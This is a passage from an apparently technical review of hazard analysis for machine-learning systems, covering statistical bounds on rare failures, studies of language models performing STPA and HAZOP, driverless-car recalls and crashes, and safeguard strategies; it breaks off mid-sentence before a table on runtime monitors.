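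The figure of about 300 failure-free runs for the delivery drone came from this approximation, which is slightly too high for small samples. With ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

Suppose workers enter the robot cell 20 times a day, and the detector misses nobody in 150 working days. With no misses in 3,000 visits, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is one per 1,000 visits, or one every 50 working days. A detector with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of going seven months without a miss, a record most managers would find reassuring.

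The bound is too optimistic if the trials are not independent. If the same eight people in orange vests make all 3,000 visits, the record contains little evidence about a visitor in a grey suit. The bound also depends on someone noticing the misses, which is unlikely if they happen while the arm is at rest.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, requires a record of events sorted into kinds. If a fleet of cars has recorded 400 events, and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, then

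$$\text{chance that the next event is of a new kind} \approx \frac{20}{400} = 5\%$$

This is because 20 of the 400 events are the only ones of their kind. If we removed one of the 400 at random, there would be a 5% chance that the other 399 included none of its kind. The next real event should have about the same chance of being a new kind if it comes from the same source.

The estimate measures how often unrecorded kinds of event occur, not how many such kinds exist. The missing 5% could consist of one fairly common kind or a thousand very rare ones, and some could be far worse than anything on record. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the record. If they file everything under "braked too late" or "braked without reason", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If they describe each event in enough detail, all 400 are unique and the estimate is 100%. Two events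 should probably count as the same kind if one change to the machine would prevent both.

Both estimates assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, but a software update changes the machine. The 3,000 visits without a miss tested the detector before retraining, so strictly speaking $n$ goes back to zero afterwards. Engineers can recover some of the evidence by running the new detector on recorded images. This works less well for a steering controller, because the new version might have taken the car to places where nobody recorded anything.

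An update can also remove old kinds of events and create new ones, so the 5% no longer applies. If the fleet has recorded only 40 events since the update and eight of those are each the only one of their kind, the new estimate is 20%, with a wide margin of error. Some of those eight kinds may already be on the old list, so the share of events that would be new to the engineers could be lower. A fleet that receives an update every few weeks may never collect enough events under one version for a useful estimate. The first snow of the winter or a move to another city can also invalidate the figures, even if the software stays the same.

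### Language models as analysts

Language models such as ChatGPT are attractive for hazard analysis because they are trained on far more text about accidents and machines than any one engineer has read, and they work quickly and cheaply. Most experiments measure how many of the hazards a model lists are correct, and fewer measure how many it misses.

In one of the earliest studies, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) coded a model's answers word by word as useful, useless or incorrect. According to Siddique, 64% of the answers contained useful information. Diemert and Weber measured their agreement only after discussing the answers, and left out words that one had coded as correct and useful and the other had coded as incorrect.

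Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on emergency braking and on a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with lists published by human experts. When they told ChatGPT only which system to analyze and which method to use, it found some new entries but missed some of the experts'. When they prompted it step by step, it found everything on the human lists and more. It did best when experts also examined each answer before asking the next question.

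This is a gain over the published lists, but it is less certain that ChatGPT caused it. The human list for the brake command had only four entries, and no second group of experts spent the same extra time on the problem without ChatGPT. Such a group might also have produced a longer list.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. For 38 commands in the electricity system, a prompt that set out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over a plain question. But the same prompt produced on average 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The general prompt therefore suits a team that wants ideas and is willing to sort through errors.

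*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test of a language model on the automatic aircraft brake example from the *STPA Handbook*. Human reviewers judged 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. An engineer reviews and extends the unsafe control actions before the model writes the scenarios, which may partly explain why the scenarios did better. The handbook has been public since 2018, so the example may also have been in the model's training data. The counts don't include unsafe control actions or scenarios that the model missed.

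Results are worse when models work alone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same diagram of a process plant and asked for complete HAZOP worksheets. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would be valid at these rates. A scenario can use the right vocabulary and still give the wrong consequence. For example, "more flow" might overfill a tank, while "less flow" might let a pump run dry, although the phrases differ by only one word.

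Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Both models failed to consider the system as a whole or to build on their earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before. These two studies used older models, so their percentages should not be taken as limits for current ones.

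### Describing a hazard and grading it

SAFARI provides a larger and more recent test. Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, descriptions of a car that produces drive force that nobody requested. Each case specified details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the positions of other road users. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, and grade severity, exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). A fixed table in ISO 26262 converts these three grades into an integrity level.

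Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the descriptions against the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated strongly with certified engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 outputs. Most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the event would unfold in the given situation was only 0.20, by GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as plausible, but many must have fitted the situation poorly.

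In one example, the experts described a car that produces drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version had a straight road and omitted the slope and the distance. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may not have been given the slope.

The grades were also poor. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a few hand-written rules, one of which assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The scores below give rare and common grades equal weight, and 1 would be perfect:

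| Task | Hand-written rules | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Exposure | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Controllability | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Integrity level | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased a dangerous type of error, with the share of cases that needed an integrity level but received none rising from 15% to 41%. An engineer may be less inclined to question a grade that follows a careful-looking explanation.

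SAFARI does not test whether a model can discover new hazards, because every case starts from the same given malfunction. That malfunction is a conventional one, and the benchmark has no cases in which a detector works as designed but misses a person. A model might do better or worse on such cases.

### Long lists at low cost

The position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* illustrates its proposal with a web service that recommends hiking trails. Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o to analyse the service. They started with 20 groups of people and organisations that it could affect, and arrived at 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With the model's help, they then merged the hazards into 50.

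Some entries are useful, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues report hazards that they would not have anticipated without the systematic analysis, but they do not count how many of the 1,159 entries were wrong or how many real hazards were missing. The example shows that a long list now takes little effort to produce, so the number of entries is an even weaker sign of quality than before.

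Tetteh and colleagues use ordinary software to guarantee that the list is complete in form. Their tool creates an empty field for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the language model has to fill each field or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, this method listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, in free text. If it omits the maintenance technician who can restart the robot arm, the tool creates no fields for the technician, and the finished table does not show that anything is missing.

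They also had the tool analyse its own design and checked the results against 21 principles for good analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of them, and a weaker pair covered 12. This suggests that better models leave out less. However, the tool's instructions already contained the principles, so the experiment tested whether the models would apply them, which is easier than discovering a hazard.

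### When should engineers see the model's draft?

A language model can add correct entries and still make the final list worse if it changes how the engineers search. Siddique describes three such effects. Engineers who start from a draft tend to think in its categories, check it instead of looking for missing hazards, and doubt any hazard they find that the draft omits. In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. Managers may also allow less time for the analysis after seeing a model produce a draft in minutes.

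With invented numbers, suppose an engineer alone finds 60% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately, their misses are independent and the team combines the lists, it has

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$$

Now suppose the engineer sees the draft first, and each of the three effects reduces the chance of finding a hazard outside it to 60% of what it was. That chance falls from 60% to $0.6 \times 0.6^3$, or about 13%. Even if the engineer keeps every correct entry in the draft, the final list contains only

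$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.13 \approx 56\%$$

of the hazards, less than the engineer would have found alone.

Nobody knows whether the effects are this strong in hazard analysis. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that engineers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft. The closest evidence cited is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose tasks differed from those of safety engineers. AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Engineers can still take the precaution with little extra effort, by writing their own list first and then asking the model what is missing.

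The 80% is also optimistic, because it holds only if the engineer and the model overlook different things. A model trained on published hazard analyses may have the same gaps. If it were trained mainly on lists like the two for the collision avoidance system, it might repeatedly suggest broken cameras and lost messages but never mention the working detector that fails to recognise a person.

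## What do recorded failures on the road show?

Once a machine is in public use, engineers can check their hazard list against its failures. For driverless cars in the United States, much of the record of failures is public. Manufacturers that recall vehicles must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them.

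### Two older crashes

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's final report. The car was travelling at roughly 20 m/s, so it was then more than 100 metres away, about three times the distance it needed to stop. The software kept reclassifying her and discarding the record of her movement. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone.

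Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. It agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020, so the cars with the revised software have only a short road record.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after such an impact.

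The hazard was a car about to move with a person beneath it. Pulling over is usually a sensible safeguard, but here it did harm without any part breaking. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the cars had returned to driverless taxi service, so this repair was never tested on the road either.

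### Five Waymo recalls

Waymo's record is more useful for judging repairs, because its cars kept driving afterwards. Five of its recalls fall between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Recall | Unsafe behaviour | Vehicles | Repair reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slows for a flooded lane but does not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
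| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final repair still in development |
| November 2026 | Does not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, in all cars by 6 November 2026 |

The first three counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. The November counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One press account gave 3,871 vehicles for November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but that is the June number.

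### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The hazard is a car passing the bus during that time. In October 2025, NHTSA began an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car in Georgia had failed to stay stopped for a school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

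NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own, unusually clear account of the mechanism. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car stopping for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

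The triggering condition was therefore an ordinary school bus at an ordinary stop, in a position where the software predicted that the bus driver wanted to move. The cars had recognised the bus, since they were stopped or stopping for it. In STPA, the control-loop method, this is a stop command that ended too soon. The new prediction method was probably a trained model, as is usual for this task, but Waymo does not say so. The rule that gave "do not block" precedence over "stay stopped" may well have been ordinary code.

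Waymo's first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past. Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the cars received corrected software that stops them from giving priority to clearing the road. Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after every car had been repaired. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

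The school district in Austin, Texas, gave a different count. Its letter, described by The Robot Report, listed 19 school bus passings since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, though some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

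A delayed update cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

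This case involves the same hazard but a different mechanism. The car correctly stopped and referred a question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not published what the assistant could see, so the cause might be inattention, a poor picture or a badly worded question. The repair mainly changed how the software weighs blocking a bus against staying put, which does not protect against a wrong answer from a person. The repaired software also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo does not describe, and they did not prevent this case either.

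### Did the school-bus repair work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. A recall query is the agency's procedure for checking whether a recall has solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a register entry based on press reports, the agency opened it because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had finished the repair.

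This shows that the repair did not remove the hazard. It does not show that the repair had no effect, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Between that date and the query there were about 36 weeks of school, allowing roughly for holidays. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, the share after the repair would have been

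$$\frac{36}{36 + 9} = 80\%$$

Incidents had become about four times rarer per week if "majority" meant 51%, but almost five times more common if it meant 95%. The comparison is also valid only if people reported incidents equally well in both periods, which is doubtful after a year of publicity.

*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the first one did not. But citations are an incomplete count of illegal passes, because a car gets one only if a camera or a police officer records the pass. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation.

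Waymo could truthfully report that it had repaired the mechanism it found in October, but the hazard that concerned the public and the regulator had at least one other mechanism. Linking each hazard to its causes, as suggested earlier, would make it clear that repairing one mechanism may not remove the hazard, before anyone declares a repair complete.

### Closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June decided to issue a recall.

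The hazard is a car moving at speed where people are working on foot. Waymo attributes this to the cars wrongly putting the avoidance of other freeway hazards first "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These failures need different fixes. A car that does not recognise the zone may need better training images of cones and signs, while one that recognises it but enters to avoid, say, a slow lorry needs different priorities. Waymo does not state how many of the seven cars failed in each way.

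The June repair addressed both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the new recall report (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones.

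| Period | Days | Recorded entries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April to 18 May | 38 | At least 13 |
| 1 October to 9 November | 40 | 11 |

These numbers give little reason to think that the June repair achieved much, but they are inconclusive. The fleet had grown by the autumn, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

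The entries also come in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Several cars probably met the same closure and made the same mistake because they run the same software, although Waymo does not confirm this. Human drivers misread cones more or less independently, but one badly placed row can lead every car in a fleet that reaches it into the workers' area until someone notices. Engineers who estimate risk by counting cars would then treat one event as seven, and those who count sites would underestimate how many people it endangers.

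In another incident, which involved no cones, a Waymo car tried to pass a patrol car that was weaving across the freeway lanes with its lights on to slow all traffic. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the police in California sometimes use this "traffic break" to give crews time to remove debris or deal with an accident. Better maps of planned closures would not have helped, because this closure was moving and unplanned.

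The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in mid-November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed both November recalls on Thursday of that week and was still working on a final repair for the closed lanes. The company reported no collisions or injuries from them. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents this hazard there but shrinks the operational design domain.

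### Water and hand signals

The flood recall in May came from a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The car had clearly recognized the hazard, so the failure was in its response. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. NHTSA asked for a description of the lasting remedy, but the report did not contain one.

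So in the school-bus and flood cases, and possibly in some of the freeway cases, the software had the information it needed and gave it too little weight. This also happened in the simulations described earlier, where a model detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on. A team that looked for hazards only by asking what the detector might miss would have overlooked these cases.

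The hand-signal recall followed a collision. A car obeyed a police officer directing traffic at a junction, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo has published little more, so the cause has to be inferred. The software probably treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction and let the car move. A human driver would remember being told to wait. If this inference is right, the failure resembles the Uber crash, where the software also lost information it already had. Waymo finished the update on 6 November 2026, too recently for anyone to judge it from the road record.

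### Tesla and the driver who is supposed to watch

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Every failure that ends in a crash therefore involves two controllers, and investigators have to examine both.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The hazard is that the car keeps its speed when neither the software nor the driver can see far enough ahead. NHTSA investigated whether the system can detect that visibility has become too poor and respond appropriately. The opening documents give no mechanism. A plausible one is that glare degrades the camera image and the software does not detect the loss, so it reports an empty road with normal confidence. Tesla relies mainly on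 cameras, so the car may have no other kind of sensor that could reveal the error.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations with the system in use. The reports include six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, four of them with injuries. Several complaints concerned one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the agency that it had dealt with the problem there. If the repair worked, the junction's layout may have been unusual, or a general weakness may remain and reappear at other junctions with similar lights. Opening an investigation does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

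Driver complacency of the kind Salay and colleagues described may have played a part, but the complaints do not show how attentive the drivers were.

### Safer than human drivers?

The fleet that had all these failures may still crash much less often than human drivers do. Rivers cites a September 2026 figure from Waymo that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Brady (2025) reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported an earlier version of the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

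Serious crashes are rare, so the estimated reduction is based on few events. In an invented example, human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes over the same distance in which driverless cars had three, a reduction of 95%. By the usual statistical method, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the lower end.

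The comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers has more serious weaknesses than a small sample. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it depends on many choices in estimating how often people would have crashed on the same roads, at the same times and in similar cars. The company can also stop driving on freeways or flooded roads when they prove too difficult, while people keep driving there, so a fair benchmark has to exclude the same conditions. Underreporting biases the comparison against Waymo, because people often do not report minor crashes to the police, while the company has to report its own. This bias is smaller for serious crashes, which are hard to conceal.

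Software updates cause a further problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, a lower death rate than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to Brady. The software that drove past school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for that version would be

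$$\frac{3}{18 \text{ million}} \approx 17 \text{ deaths per 100 million miles}$$

which is about 15 times the human rate. A good long-run average therefore mostly reflects other versions of the software, and it can reassure people about a new one only if the new one behaves like its predecessors. The school-bus failure arose precisely because a new version did not.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash, such as the 12 cited bus passings. Twelve passings without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since they would be compatible with a 22% chance of hitting a child each time. The real chance was surely far lower, because the cars were still using their sensors to detect people. But children only occasionally step out in front of a bus, so a fleet could pass many buses before its crash rate changed.

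In January 2026, an injury to a child was added to the count. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car struck the child, causing minor injuries. The crash resembles the worked example of Nolte and colleagues, in which a car passes parked vehicles too fast for a hidden pedestrian. A human driver might have hit the child harder, or might have slowed down earlier on seeing children and a crossing guard. A crash rate can't be used to tell which is true, so the agency investigates the individual case.

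Human drivers also often fail to stop for school buses. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers make this mistake before it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant if the aim is fewer injuries overall. It does not excuse the failure, because one software change can correct thousands of cars at once and nothing similar exists for human drivers.

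### Could engineers have listed these failures beforehand?

Most of the failures fit an entry that a team could have written before the cars drove without anyone on board:

| Failure | Possible entry | Method that prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Person crosses away from a crosswalk; detection is intermittent | Guide words for camera recognition |
| Cruise, 2023 | Car pulls over while a person is underneath | Unsafe control action: command given |
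| School bus, 2025 | Car ends its stop while the red lights are flashing | Unsafe control action: stopped too soon |
| School bus, January 2026 | Remote assistant gives permission while the stop arm is out | Control diagram that includes people |
| Closed lanes, 2026 | Car steers into a closed lane to avoid another hazard | Unsafe control action: command given |
| Hand signals, 2026 | Something hides the officer while traffic must wait | Guide word "intermittent" |

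This is easier with hindsight, since the same methods would also produce hundreds of entries for events that never happened. But few of these situations are unusual. Roadworks and school buses are part of normal driving in an American city, and Smith and colleagues used roadworks as an example of a hazard in 2020. The traffic break is more likely to have surprised someone from outside California, although the local police could have described it in an interview.

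The mechanisms are harder to foresee than the hazards. An analyst could have listed the hazard "car ends its stop too soon" years earlier and found no fault, because the rule about priority vehicles did no harm until the predictions changed. That entry needed a test that engineers would repeat with every release. The new software would drive through a large set of simulated school-bus stops, and a program would check whether the car stayed stopped until the bus's lights went off. The recall report does not mention such a test, though Waymo may have had one that did not include the right situations.

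### What the public documents leave out

Outsiders cannot reconstruct most of these failures in more detail. In the recall reports for the school buses, the flooded road and the June freeway problem, the field "Description of the cause" is empty. The descriptions of the defects partly explain the cause, but they do not show whether a trained model or hand-written code set the wrong priority. An engineer at another company would need to know this to check for the same weakness.

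Published crash reports have other gaps. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a website copy of a report on a collision in Houston in May 2026, has a marker in place of the day and the street names. Without these details, readers cannot look up the weather, find the roadworks or notice that two cars failed at the same junction. The report also lists the automated system as not engaged, although according to the narrative it was driving until the test driver took over just before the impact. The label matters little here because the other driver had run a red light, but if the software had caused the crash, the same label could lead a researcher to exclude it from the count.

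Tesla withheld more in 2025, when it had the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports redacted as confidential business information. Only the time, the place and a few standard fields remained, so readers could count the crashes but could not tell what the cars had done.

Companies have reasons for some of this secrecy, including protecting passengers' privacy and keeping valuable software from competitors. Regulators can demand more information than they publish. According to Brady, NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about the school buses and asked it to document similar incidents. But the hazard lists remain private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo overlooked the possibility that a car would stop for a school bus and then drive on too soon, or listed it and relied on a safeguard that did not work.

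## How does a hazard list lead to a choice of safeguards?

A hazard list tells engineers how harm could come about, and a safeguard has to interrupt that chain somewhere. Varshney and Alemzadeh sort the options into four strategies that engineers have long used for other machines:

| Strategy | Traditional example | Version for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen | Use a model that people can read, without inputs that have no causal link to the answer |
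| Safety reserves | Build a part to bear more than the expected load | Choose the model that holds up best across the conditions that might occur |
| Safe failure | Fit a fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | Let the model decline to answer, then stop the machine or hand over |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warning signs | Open the training data to outside inspection |

Using a readable model is a weaker form of inherently safe design than filling an airship with helium, which cannot burn, because the model can still miss a worker. But engineers can find and remove a bad rule from a readable model, such as one that detects orange vests instead of people, before anyone relies on it. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to decide. Inherently safe design works better when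 applied to the whole machine, since a robot arm too light and slow to injure anyone would not need a person detector.

### Risk, uncertainty and the average

Varshney and Alemzadeh speak of risk when engineers know how likely each outcome is and can calculate the expected harm, and of epistemic uncertainty when engineers don't know the probabilities or know them only in part. A manufacturer that has tested thousands of brake hoses can estimate how often one bursts, but nobody has such a figure for what pedestrians will wear next winter. The distinction matters in practice because more tests of the same kind make an estimate of risk more precise but do little about situations that the tests leave out. This holds even if probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, as some decision theorists think.

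Training for the lowest average error deals only with risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detector A misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at dusk, while detector B misses 2% and 4%:

| Share of pedestrians met at dusk | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 3.0% |

If the test recordings contain 10% dusk, A has the better average and the team installs it. If the team does not know the true share, it can build in a safety reserve by choosing the model $h$ with the smallest value of

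$$\max_{\theta}\,\big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown condition, the share of dusk. $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected loss under that condition, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss of the best available model. For shares between 10% and 50%, A's loss can exceed B's by up to 2.5 percentage points, while B's can exceed A's by at most 0.3, so the team would choose B. Choosing this way protects only against conditions that someone thought to include in $\theta$.

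The National Academies suggest dividing the operational design domain into scenarios and setting an error target for each, with the strictest targets where errors do the most harm. Developers then collect data for each scenario until the model meets its target, so training cannot improve average performance by making the model worse on rare cases.

### What developers can prevent

Smith and colleagues define hazard contribution modes by whether an output was expected and whether it was accurate. They conclude that developers can largely prevent the expected contributions, but that the unexpected ones require detection and recovery while the machine is running. For example, a team that knows about removed lane markings can add images of them to the training data, penalise the resulting errors in the training objective and test for them, but it cannot do this for a situation that nobody has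 thought of.

Another good reason to follow the rule is that recovery can act on the hazard itself, while prevention acts only on a mechanism that leads to it. Extra training images of reflective strips remove one reason a car might miss a pedestrian. A separate device that brakes for any solid object in the car's path protects the pedestrian whatever the reason for the miss. Waymo's school-bus repair was preventive, and a car later passed a bus because of a different mechanism.

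Narrowing the operational design domain is often the quickest form of prevention, as when Waymo took its cars off the freeways. Something then has to enforce the limit. Satellite positioning can show that a car is on a freeway, but fog is harder to detect. The National Academies advise developers to "surround" the domain with training examples of every way the machine could leave it, and then to set the detector to catch practically all departures at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

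The other main form of prevention is targeted data collection. The National Academies describe a loop in which the machine flags something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and the team collects examples, retrains the detector and adapts the path planning. To decide whether to collect more data, the team can plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of examples. More data will help if the curve is still rising. Once it has flattened, the remaining errors may come from noisy sensors or careless labels, and a better camera could help more than additional examples. Smith and colleagues also warn that very diverse data can keep the training procedure from settling on a solution.

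### How accurate must a lane detector be?

Developers need a target to know when to stop. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work on deriving such targets systematically and tracing them back to the safety of the whole machine.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, worked through an example. A car 1.8 metres wide keeps to the middle of a 3.7-metre highway lane at 31 m/s (112 km/h), using a learned lane detector:

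| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Leaves the safe area less than once in 100 million hours |
| Perception | Error in the sideways position never exceeds 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row, except in about one in 200 million hours |
| Learned lane detector | Accuracy of at least 88.9%; finds more than 91.0% of markings; more than 99.5% of its detections are real |

Nobody could test the first requirement directly, because by the usual rule that would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. The requirements on the detector are easy to measure on a set of images. The safety of the car therefore depends on the reasoning that links the levels of requirements.

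One step in that reasoning is weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that, for errors that tend to persist from one image to the next, at least 97.3% of outputs must be correct. They then accepted 88.9%, arguing that other parts of the system and offline tests provide some protection, but they do not show how much.

Stricter rules apply to repeatable errors. If a certain input always produces the same mistake, the probability of error on that input is 1, so a low average error rate doesn't protect the people in a car that encounters it. Developers have to remove such errors. If they find one during validation, their earlier assumptions no longer hold and they have to reopen the safety process. To cover the whole domain, the team starts with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, then adds rain and other conditions until it has included all the relevant ones.

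### How often do monitors get it wrong?

Prevention always leaves some errors, and runtime monitors are meant to catch them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the design limits. A novelty monitor compared each image's brightness and three other properties with those of the training data. An error monitor looked for unusual values inside the network.

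By a strict standard for placing the box around the runway, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last one follows from them:

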